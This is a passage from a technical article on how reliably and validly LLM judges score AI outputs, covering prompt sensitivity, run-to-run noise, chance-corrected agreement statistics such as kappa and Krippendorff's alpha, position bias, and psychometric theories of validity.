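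Zhu shows this with two further statistics that users might mistake for a judge's accuracy. For pass marks from four to seven statements, between 90% and 96% of the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were correct. A version of the dependability index designed for pass marks was 0.52 to 0.74 for the judge, but only 0.54 to 0.68 even for the error-free verdicts. Livingston-Lewis accuracy, which estimates how often a decision matches the one a person's true score would give, was 0.75 to 0.85 for the error-free verdicts. Livingston-Lewis accuracy treats the ten statements as a sample from a longer list and counts variation due to the choice of statements as error. This is useful to an examiner who wants to know whether a candidate would pass with other questions, but it doesn't show whether the judge has applied this checklist correctly.

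Zhu recommends that teams with some correct labels also compute every coefficient on those labels, and report the judge's error rates separately. In this study the judge marked 10.4% of the missing statements as present and only 0.1% of the present statements as missing, so it would pass too many answers. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A team that knew this could rewrite those lines, but it could not have identified them from a KR-20 of 0.52.

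Zhu proposes that teams without labels score the same answers under several wordings of the judge's instructions. Repeating one wording is no substitute, because a judge that always repeats itself gets a retest coefficient of 1.000 however inaccurate it is. This happened in an earlier pilot with 20 answers, where the judge gave identical scores on two runs. In simulations with three wordings, a judge that never varied under a given wording had an average wording component of 0.177, compared with a variance of about 1 between answers. Its absolute coefficient averaged 0.865, but the middle 90% of simulated studies ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 because three wordings are too few for a precise estimate.

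Zhu did not carry out this study with a real judge. The study would show how much scores depend on the wording, but not whether the scores are correct. If a judge accepted the same missing statements under every wording, those errors would add nothing to the wording variance. The coefficient would also still depend on how much the answers differ, so Zhu advises reporting the wording component beside it.

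### Changing the prompt, the run and the judge

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made small changes to the prompts of seven judges by adding typos, adding line breaks or replacing a few words with synonyms. Their statistical model assumes that every item has one underlying quality and that each prompt has its own way of converting quality into ratings. From this model they calculated a reliability coefficient and a separate measure of prompt sensitivity. To get the second, they measured how much estimated quality varied among items that received the same rating, then compared that amount across prompts. They consider a variation of up to 10% acceptable.

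When the judges rated images, their reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the variation across prompts was between 16% and 132%, so high reliability did not mean that the prompt was unimportant. The sensitivity measure is indirect and would not change if a prompt raised every rating by one point.

Choi and colleagues take a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is not fundamentally capable of judging. Zhu objects that this coefficient, too, depends on how much the items differ. When Choi and colleagues had seven judges rate whether chatbot replies were understandable, all seven had coefficients between 0.34 and 0.53. The judges may all have been incapable, but the coefficients could also be low because nearly all the replies were understandable, which would fit Zhu's objection.

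More thorough rewording can change the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models which of two answers was better, using two sets of instructions with the same meaning. On ten questions, the rewording changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

Yagubyan's main experiment repeated each comparison 50 times on 29 questions, with the same instructions each time. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. The figure was above 20% for 28% of the questions, but no more than about 5% for half of them. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, so the comparisons were harder than many that developers need. The order of the two answers also changed at random between trials, so the 13.6% includes the effects of order as well as run-to-run noise.

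Much of the noise comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting it to zero reduced the rate of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, at temperature zero and with the answers in a fixed order. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.4% of the verdicts. All the disagreement came from ten prompts, and the same model won overall in every run.

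The judges in Yagubyan's study also gave each answer a score out of ten, and 44.7% of the variance in these scores came from differences between repeated scores on the same question. The scores averaged more than 9, so their narrow spread probably inflated that share.

Repeating trials makes verdicts more stable. Yagubyan calculates that a majority vote of 11 trials has, on average across the questions, a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. But that larger majority is only the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

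Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) checked accuracy against reference labels in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. On one set of deliberately difficult comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 model agreed with the labels 46.3% of the time with a single vote and 48.2% with the majority of five votes. The errors of repeated votes from the Qwen3 judges correlated at between 0.94 and 0.97, so five votes contained little more information than one. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

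Yang and colleagues mainly studied what happens when the answers stay the same and the judge changes. They compared each model with the next larger or newer one in two families of four, on three of their four datasets, which gave 18 comparisons. After correction for the number of tests, only two showed a clear change. Both were gains from replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the 4-billion-parameter one, on different datasets. The best judge was GLM-5.1 on two of the four datasets, MiniMax-M2.7 on one and mimo-v2-pro on one. In the terms of generalizability theory, judges and datasets interact, so a judge's accuracy on one dataset is an uncertain guide to its accuracy on another.

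### Sending the same request again

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, set out to learn whether a language model could predict from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. (The first author is not the Zhu of the KR-20 study.) They registered in advance how closely the model's repeated judgments had to agree before they would use those judgments. After 52,988 requests, they had not got past this check.

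In their first version, the judge answered A or B, one of which meant "correct". When they swapped the meanings, the ranking of the four solutions to a problem tended to reverse, with a median rank correlation of −0.63 between the two assignments. If they had used only one assignment, the judge's preference for a letter would have become part of each solution's score. They therefore asked every question both ways and averaged the results, much as developers can average over wordings.

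The new version also failed. When Zhu and Zhang repeated the measurements in the same session, the median rank correlation was 0.40, below the 0.90 they had required. This median is based on 31 groups of four solutions, not on the full number of requests. Yet the probabilities that the judge assigned to the solutions were stable, typically changing by only 0.007. The correlation was low because in about 84% of the problems the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, which left almost nothing to rank. The smallest gap between neighbouring solutions was typically less than a billionth, so tiny fluctuations could change their order. The 0.40 therefore reflects the choice of solutions as much as the judge. In simulations, the correlation never reached 0.90, even with 748,000 calls to the judge.

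In a second campaign the judge ranked ten solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests and repeated them at least 24 hours later. Only 78 produced the same ranking, although 95 had the same solution in first place and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order. They first attributed the changes to something that happened overnight. To test this, they ran five sessions on each of two days. Two sessions on the same day typically gave identical rankings for 80.5% of the requests, and two sessions on different days for 80.0%. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. A day's gap therefore added almost nothing to the disagreement, and waiting longer between repeats would not have helped.

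Four commercial providers had typical same-day agreement of between 74% and 88%. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server, using software designed to give the same output however many requests it processed together. Excluding malformed replies, the rankings matched 98.7% of the time when the server was otherwise idle and 89.3% when it was handling other requests. Server load is therefore another facet, which customers of a commercial service usually cannot observe or control. Zhu and Zhang could not establish whether load also caused the disagreement at the commercial providers. The technical details that those providers return with each reply did not settle the question, because they stayed the same in the 24-hour test while 22 of the 100 rankings changed.

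## Agreement between raters and the correction for chance

When different people or models label the same items, researchers usually report how often the raters agree. Raw agreement is the share of items to which both raters gave the same label, and some of that agreement is luck. In an example from Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, two people decide whether photographs contain a guitar without looking at them. Each rolls a die and says yes only on a six, and they agree 72% of the time. If each rolled two dice and said yes only on a double six, they would agree 95% of the time.

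The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the chance agreement. To find *p*ₑ, researchers multiply the two raters' rates of using each label and add up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who each sort every item into unordered categories. Fleiss' kappa is for larger panels, whose members may change from item to item as long as each item gets the same number of labels. On a five-point scale, both treat a disagreement between 4 and 5 as being as serious as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when the ratings are close.

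Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to the coefficient alpha of test theory, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is the average distance between labels of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The researcher chooses the distance, such as 0 or 1 for unordered categories or the squared difference for numbers. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. For two raters and unordered categories, alpha is approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes them as equivalent. Alpha is lower than kappa if one rater says yes more often than the other, because it calculates chance disagreement from both raters' pooled labels.

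For numerical scores, researchers use the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from differences between items. Its consistency and absolute-agreement forms are the relative and absolute coefficients of generalizability theory, with raters as the facet. Suppose one teacher gives three essays 50, 60 and 70, and another gives them 60, 70 and 80. The consistency form ignores the constant 10-point gap between the teachers, so it equals 1. The absolute-agreement form also counts the variance between teachers, which is 50, alongside the variance between essays, which is 100, so it equals 100/150, or 0.67. A third form is used when different raters score each item, so researchers cannot separate a rater's generosity from noise.

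The following table combines James's account with the selection rules in Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*.

| Who rates | Unordered categories | Ordered categories | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two raters on every item | Cohen's kappa | weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | intraclass correlation |
| Three or more raters, same number per item | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha or intraclass correlation |
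| Labels missing, or number of raters varies | Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha |

### Two kappas at 90% agreement

Suppose two raters each label 100 items from one collection and 100 from another.

| | Mostly yes | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 85 | 45 |
| Both say no | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
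| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first collection, each rater says yes to 90% of the items, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. In the second, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

Correcting for chance can reverse a comparison. In *Does Multiple Choice Have a Future in the Age of Generative AI?* (2024), two researchers marked tutors' written answers as right or wrong. They agreed on 90.3% of the answers in one lesson and 85.1% in another, but kappa was 0.55 in the first and 0.70 in the second. These figures imply chance agreement of about 78% in the first lesson and 50% in the second.

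Kappa depends on how common each label is, which many researchers regard as a defect and some call the kappa paradox. The two collections in the table could come from equally accurate raters. Suppose each rater mislabels 5.3% of items, whether the right label is yes or no, and their errors are independent. They would produce the "evenly split" column if half the items were truly yes, and the "mostly yes" column if 94.7% were. Kappa would be 0.80 in the first case and 0.44 in the second.

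Their labels would be less useful in the other collection, however, because half of each rater's "no" labels would be wrong there, compared with about 5% in the evenly split one. When two raters say "no" equally often, kappa equals the correlation between their labels. It then behaves like the reliability of a test, which is lower in a selective class even if the test is equally precise there. Kappa is therefore a reasonable measure of how well these labels distinguish these items, but a poor measure of the raters' skill. Fixed thresholds for kappa have the same problem. On a widely used scale, kappas above 0.41 are "moderate" and those above 0.61 are "substantial", so the same two raters would get a different grade for each collection.

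Gwet's AC1 reduces this dependence by estimating chance agreement differently. *ANVIL* (2026), in which computer science teachers rated AI-generated analogies and animations, reports AC1 for this reason. In the example above, AC1 is 0.88 for the mostly-yes collection and 0.80 for the evenly split one. However, if a third rater said yes to everything without looking, comparing them with either of the other raters on the mostly-yes collection would give a raw agreement of 0.90, a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89, so kappa is preferable here if careless raters are a concern.

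In the extreme case, all the correct labels are the same. This happens with the standard loader for RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing AI judges, which always puts the better answer first. Chance agreement then equals raw agreement, and every judge's kappa is 0. This result is awkward but defensible, because a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score on such data. Shuffling the order of the answers within each pair solves the problem. For two categories, researchers can also publish the counts for all four combinations of the two raters' labels. In the mostly-yes collection, these counts show that the raters agreed on only 5 of the 15 items that at least one of them labelled no.

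### When human labels are a standard

Kappa is the same whichever rater comes first, so calling the human labels "ground truth" does not change the kappa between them and an LLM judge's labels. Agreement with human labels is evidence that the judge is valid only if there is reason to accept those labels as a standard. Otherwise, it is only agreement between two raters, who may both be wrong.

Sometimes a model agrees with human labels for a good reason. If doctors label scans after seeing biopsy results, a model that agrees with them is probably detecting the disease. If people say which answer they prefer, their replies are direct evidence of their preferences, though not of which answer is correct. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that how assertive a text is affects how many factual errors people perceive in it. A judge with the same bias would agree with the human labels more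 closely than a judge that counted the errors correctly.

Expertise does not guarantee agreement. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of AI replies about mental health. Their intraclass correlations were between 0.087 and 0.295, and Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, meaning that they disagreed more than chance would predict. A judge can't agree closely with all three, and agreeing with one of them would prove little. More raters help if the disagreement is random. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that a reliable benchmark needs at least ten raters per item, rather than the usual three to five.

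Unofficial Google Data Science suggests comparing two groups of raters with a version of kappa that pairs each label from one group with each label from the other. It treats the result as a measure of validity when one group consists of experts, but notes that experts make mistakes and some questions have no correct answer. Bavaresco (2025) compared 11 language models with human annotations from 20 datasets and found that agreement varied with the property being judged and the annotators' expertise.

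The labels must also be independent of the system under test. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated 12 teaching videos, and a researcher then set the "ground truth" after reading their ratings, their discussion and the AI system's comments, so the AI could have influenced the labels used to grade it. The study therefore also compared the AI with an average of the ratings the experts gave before seeing its comments, excluding the highest and lowest.

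Random error in human labels, by contrast, makes a good judge look worse. If two raters each have a reliability of 0.5 and independent errors, their scores correlate at 0.5. A perfect measure of their shared true score would correlate with either of them at √0.5, or 0.71. This is higher than the correlation between the raters, so the measure would seem to outperform them, but it is still well below 1. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) uses test theory to estimate such ceilings for weighted kappa, because the human marks in essay-scoring benchmarks contain errors.

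Hardy (2025) addresses evaluation with unreliable annotations from both models and humans in *"All that Glitters"*. In *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, a companion study of classroom transcripts, the models' ratings of teaching quality correlated with human ratings better than the average human rater's did. By the arithmetic above, a model could achieve this by having less random error than a person, even if it had learned every bias that the raters share. Hardy also compared the models' aggregate scores with students' learning outcomes and found that they aligned. This is stronger evidence, because learning outcomes do not depend on what the raters thought of the lesson. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, want educational researchers to use such evidence more and to stop treating agreement between humans as the test that labelled data must pass.

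### Twenty-one judges and three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 LLM judges with the labels of three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons between two answers, labelled with expert human preferences that include ties. JudgeBench has 350 comparisons labelled for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, which Norman and colleagues showed in random order. They call their measure of raw agreement "exact match".

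| Benchmark | Exact match | Kappa | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 38.6 |
| JudgeBench | 0.65 to 0.96 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 23.7 |
| RewardBench | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10.2 |

Norman and colleagues conclude that exact match greatly overstates how well judges can tell answers apart, because it rewards chance agreement. They attribute the large gap on MT-Bench to its balanced labels, which they say raise chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it. When two raters use the labels at the same rates, chance agreement is the sum of the squared rates, which is smallest when all labels are equally common. In the example of the two collections, chance agreement was 0.50 for the evenly split items and 0.82 for the others.

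The MT-Bench figures themselves show that something else is involved. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

*p*ₒ − κ = *p*ₑ(1 − κ).

Gemini 3.1 Pro had an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. If both came from the same comparisons, chance agreement would be (0.849 − 0.511)/(1 − 0.511), or 0.69. But if humans choose the first answer, the second answer and a tie equally often, chance agreement is one third however the judge answers, and Norman and colleagues use that figure. An exact match of 0.849 would then give a kappa of 0.77. If there were no ties and humans chose each answer equally often, chance agreement would be one half and kappa would be 0.70.

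The likely explanation is that the two statistics cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues say that exact match leaves out comparisons that the humans called a tie, but do not say the same of kappa. If kappa includes the ties and chance agreement is one third, Gemini's raw agreement over all comparisons was about 0.67. Of the 34-point gap, about 18 points would then come from leaving out the ties and 16 from the correction for chance. Confirming this would require the full table of verdicts and labels.

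The RewardBench results also contradict their explanation. They describe the benchmark's labels as imbalanced, but random ordering makes the two positions equally likely to be correct. The reported figures imply chance agreement between 0.50 and 0.60, as expected with balanced labels. The gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement is small because judges rarely disagree with the labels, and when chance agreement is one half, the gap equals the rate of disagreement.

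Chance therefore cannot explain all of the 34 to 41 points. Raw agreement is still a poor substitute for kappa, and the top kappa of 0.511 on MT-Bench still indicates substantial disagreement with the human experts.

The benchmarks also differ in their labels, which mark correct answers in JudgeBench and record experts' preferences in MT-Bench. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench. Random disagreement among the experts could have limited the newer model's score on MT-Bench, or the experts may value something other than correctness, and kappa alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

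### Judges that favour a position

Norman and colleagues also repeated each comparison three to five times at temperature zero and showed the answers in both orders. A judge has position bias if it tends to favour answers in a particular position. They measure this bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons, across both orders, that the answer shown first wins.

On MT-Bench, two judges had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, and a bias of 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Generalizability theory predicts this combination, although Norman and colleagues call it a consistency–bias paradox. When every repetition presents the answers in the same order, order is a hidden facet, so a preference for one position makes the judge's verdicts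 more consistent.

The size of the bias is less certain than its existence. Swapping the answers changed Qwen's verdict on 18.9% of the MT-Bench comparisons. If Qwen never declared a tie, its position bias by the stated definition could be at most half that rate, or about 0.095, because a judge that picks the same answer in both orders chooses each position once. Either ties affected the figure of 0.192, or Norman and colleagues calculated it differently from their definition. The rate of changed verdicts is easier to interpret, and on JudgeBench it was 36.7% for Qwen and 21.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

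High test-retest reliability does not imply position bias either. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a reliability of 0.977, changed only 3.5% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers were swapped, and had the highest kappa on that benchmark. Swapping the order requires no correct labels, and it distinguishes Gemini from Qwen, whose retest reliability is nearly the same. But a judge whose verdicts do not depend on order can still choose the wrong answer.

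### How often researchers report a correction

Caban surveyed 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on the evaluation of AI agents and related topics, and reported that 26 gave no chance-corrected statistic. The survey's own table shows 31, because 26 papers reported no agreement measure and another five reported only raw agreement. Five of the 55 papers involved no rating of their own, and excluding them leaves 26 of 50 without a correction for chance.

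These figures do not show how common the omission is in the field, because Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, and some categories consisted of papers expected to lack a suitable statistic. The survey's stronger claim, that the measure was mismatched, incomplete or missing in 80% of the papers, also depends on judgment. Caban and three language models classified all the papers independently. They agreed well on which statistic each paper reported (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834), but less well on whether the paper had used it correctly (0.549). The four raters' estimates of the misuse rate ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations that the models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

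A very poor grader can go unnoticed if it isn't compared with human raters. In one study that Caban cites, two human annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.835, while a text-matching program agreed with each of them at only 0.049. A single GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.567 and a panel of three models reached 0.432, so adding judges did not help.

Caban also proposes that the validity of an evaluation of AI agents is at most the product of three numbers, one each for the choice of tasks, the simulation of users and the judging. Values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 would give at most 0.42. Caban presents this as a conceptual bound that assumes independent failures, not as a proved theorem. It is best read as a warning that problems accumulate, because the third number is an agreement coefficient such as kappa, which depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. Replacing the mostly-yes collection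 with the evenly split one would raise that number from 0.44 to 0.80 and nearly double the limit on validity, even though the raters had not improved.

A benchmark that grades answers by a fixed rule has no third number, because there is no second rater. Caban's example is a rule that accepts any answer containing "Paris" when the question is the capital of France. The rule would pass an answer stating that Paris is not the capital every time.

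## What validity means and what reliability implies about it

Most people would call the "Paris" rule invalid, even though it is perfectly consistent. Explaining why requires an account of validity, and psychologists have proposed several. These accounts differ on what would show that a measure has failed and on whether a valid measure must be reliable.

### Correlation with a criterion

On the oldest account, a test is valid to the extent that its scores correlate with a criterion, an outside measure of what its users care about. In the procedure Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, an investigator gives people the test, obtains an independent criterion measure for the same people and computes the correlation. Psychologists call the result predictive validity if the criterion is measured later than the test, and concurrent validity if it is measured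 at about the same time. On this account, a test can fail only if the correlation is too low for its purpose. For example, a block-arranging test that predicts job performance is valid for hiring even if the employer has no interest in how well people arrange blocks.

This works well when nobody disputes the criterion, but Cronbach and Meehl object that the criterion is sometimes no better than the test. In their example, a psychologist treats counting the dots in a figure as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign as straightening blotters, so a low correlation between the test and the ratings would not show which was at fault. Checking the psychiatrist's ratings against a better criterion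 would raise the same question about that criterion.

People can also come to trust a test more than the criterion it was first judged against. People first judged temperature by touch, and the mercury thermometer had to agree roughly with their judgments to be of interest. It then proved more consistent than touch and fitted physical laws better, so people no longer check thermometers against touch. Similarly, psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because its scores agreed with teachers' opinions, but later trusted the scale over the teachers when the two conflicted.

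Some psychologists proposed that a new test could inherit the validity of an established one that it correlates with. Cronbach and Meehl accept this only if the two correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variance of its own. The arithmetic supports them. If the new test correlates with the old one at *a*, and the old one correlates with job performance at *b*, the new test's correlation with job performance can be as low as

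*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

When *a* and *b* are both 0.8, this guarantees a correlation of only 0.28. When both are 0.7, the correlation could be zero.

### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validity for targets that no criterion fully captures. In their view, a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a nomological network, the system of laws that connects it with other constructs and with things people can observe. Investigators derive predictions about test scores from the network and then check those predictions.

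Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an examination. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, the anxiety interpretation gains support, because ambition would not explain this pattern well.

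A failed prediction counts against the test, and a correlation can be too high as well as too low. For example, an intelligence test item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because children of the same age differ in intelligence. But if two tests of one construct do not correlate, the fault may lie in either test or in the theory, and an investigator can always blame the theory. Cronbach and Meehl limit this defense by arguing that someone whose predictions keep failing has defined the construct too loosely and must give up the claim.

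They also wanted investigators to estimate how much of a test's variance comes from the construct. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that comes from creativity is 0.60², or 36%. That share therefore seems to be between 36% and 84%. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed this advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

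The same reasoning can show that an AI benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, is mislabelled. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. One of these benchmarks, BBQ, tests for social bias with questions about ambiguous situations. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also have reasoned badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

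### Consequences and arguments

By the 1950s psychologists were distinguishing several types of validity. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined them by defining validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the "interpretations and actions" that people base on scores. He treated correlations with a criterion, coverage of the subject and tests of theoretical predictions as evidence for this judgment.

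Messick names two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the construct, as a spelling test would if it contained only short words. Construct-irrelevant variance is reliable variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. The marker in the earlier spelling test introduced it by taking points off for untidy handwriting. A science exam also has it if its questions are so hard to read that weak readers score badly whatever they know about science.

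Messick's most disputed proposal was to include the social consequences of testing in validity. A test that keeps people out of a job harms them, but for Messick this counts against validity only if the harm comes from one of those two threats. If the test correctly shows that applicants lack a skill the job requires, he regards the harm as a problem of social policy. This restriction makes the proposal less radical, because a bad outcome mainly gives evaluators a reason to look for a flaw in the measurement. Some measurement specialists still argued that including consequences overburdens the concept of validity. Messick replied that words such as "competence" already contain value judgments, which evaluators should examine openly.

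In Michael Kane's argument-based view, evaluators decide which evidence to collect by writing down the assumptions that lead from a score to a decision, and then they test those assumptions. Kane's example from 1992, which Messick discusses, is a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions, including that calculus requires the skills in the test and that weak students benefit from the remedial course. The case for using the test fails if an important assumption is false, so it could fail even if the test measured algebra perfectly, because the remedial course might be useless. Messick cautions that evaluators may overlook an assumption. For example, Kane did not ask whether strength in one algebra skill should make up for weakness in another, although adding the marks into a total relies on the assumption that it should.

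### An attribute that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's scores.

On this view, correlation is not enough for validity. Among primary school pupils, shoe size correlates with spelling ability because both increase with age. As a measure of spelling, shoe size would therefore have some criterion validity but no causal validity, because spelling ability does not affect shoe size. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation research should study how an attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes.

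A test can be valid under one account and invalid under another. Suppose a school uses the spelling test with the handwriting penalty to choose pupils for extra lessons.

| Account | What would count as failure | Verdict on the spelling test |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion correlation | a low correlation with the criterion | may pass, especially if the criterion is a later mark that also penalises handwriting |
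| Network of predictions | results that contradict the theory of the construct | fails if typing the answers changes who does well |
| Messick's unified view | weak support for an interpretation or use | flawed, because the penalty sends good spellers with untidy writing to extra lessons |
| Kane's argument-based view | a false or unsupported assumption | fails, if the argument assumes that marks depend only on spelling |
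| Causal view | the attribute does not exist or does not affect the scores | passes, because spelling ability affects the marks |

The last verdict shows a weakness of the causal definition. Tidiness also affects the marks, so the test meets the same two conditions for tidiness and counts as a valid measure of it. Anyone who adopts the definition needs a further standard for judging how well a valid test measures its attribute.

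### Whether a test or an interpretation is valid

Messick treats validity as a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. Scores on an algebra test might support the conclusion that a student knows algebra, but not that the student will make a good engineer. The joint testing standards of three American professional bodies also define validity in terms of how scores are interpreted. According to Bandalos's *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* (2018), many people regard these standards as among the most authoritative in the social sciences.

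In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh treat validity as a property of the test. They define a test as valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. They add that what this means depends on the meaning of "measure", which differs between theories of measurement.

Part of the dispute is verbal, since both sides accept that a test can be good for one purpose and bad for another. The substantive disagreement is about evidence. Messick calls validity an "evolving property" because the judgment can change as evidence accumulates. On the causal view, new evidence changes only what people know about a test's validity. Mercury expanded with heat before physicists could explain why, so the thermometer was already valid when nobody could have shown it. Goldman's theory of knowledge likewise allows a process to be reliable without anyone being able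 to check. An AI metric that nobody has validated may therefore be valid on the causal view, though Messick's view implies that its users are not yet justified in calling it valid.

### The square-root ceiling

Whatever their account of validity, most evaluators want scores to correlate with the target. Reliability limits how far they can. In the classical model *X* = *T* + *E*, let *Y* be any quantity that the random error *E* does not correlate with. Then

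Cov(*X*, *Y*) = Cov(*T*, *Y*) + Cov(*E*, *Y*) = Cov(*T*, *Y*).

Dividing by the standard deviations of *X* and *Y* turns the left-hand side into a correlation. The right-hand side becomes the correlation of *T* and *Y* multiplied by SD(*T*)/SD(*X*). Since reliability is Var(*T*)/Var(*X*), that ratio is its square root:

correlation of *X* and *Y* = correlation of *T* and *Y* × √reliability.

No correlation exceeds 1, so a measure's observed correlation with its target is at most the square root of the measure's reliability. A measure with a reliability of 0.64 can correlate with its target at no more than 0.80. If the errors in the two sets of scores are correlated, the scores may correlate above this limit.

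If *Y* also contains random error, the same step applies to it:

observed correlation = correlation of the true scores × √(reliability of *X* × reliability of *Y*).

Rearranging this gives the correction that Spearman wanted in 1904. Suppose that two tests have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 and that their scores correlate at 0.42. The product of the reliabilities is 0.56 and its square root is 0.748, so the true scores correlate at 0.42/0.748, or about 0.56. (That the answer equals the product is a coincidence.)

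The correction can produce an impossible correlation above 1. An observed correlation of 0.70 with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, for example, would give 1.08. This can happen by chance in a small sample, because the errors on the two tests are correlated, or because the reliability estimates are too low, which is a particular risk with coefficient alpha. Even a sound correction estimates only the correlation between true scores, which include any bias. An employer who hires on observed scores gets the predictive power of the observed correlation, 0.42, not the corrected 0.56.

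### Whether a valid measure must be reliable

The ceiling is the basis of a common argument:

1. The scores of a valid measure correlate strongly with its target.
2. They cannot correlate with it more strongly than the square root of the measure's reliability.
3. A valid measure therefore has high reliability.

If "strongly" means a correlation of 0.9 or above, the reliability must be at least 0.81. The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject a premise or dispute what "reliability" refers to.

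Some definitions of validity contradict the first premise. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows an account from political science that assigns systematic error to validity and random error to reliability. Scale B, whose readings scatter around the bag's correct weight, is valid but unreliable by that account. The causal definition of Borsboom and colleagues does not require a strong correlation either. If an attribute has even a small effect on the average score, the reliability is above zero, but it could be 0.1.

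The first premise also treats validity as the ability to tell things apart, whereas accuracy requires a small random error but not a high reliability coefficient. Scale B's reliability was 0.29 on factory-filled bags, so its readings could correlate with the weights at no more than 0.54, although they were as accurate there as on assorted bags. If every bag weighed exactly 500 g, the reliability would be zero but the readings would be just as accurate.

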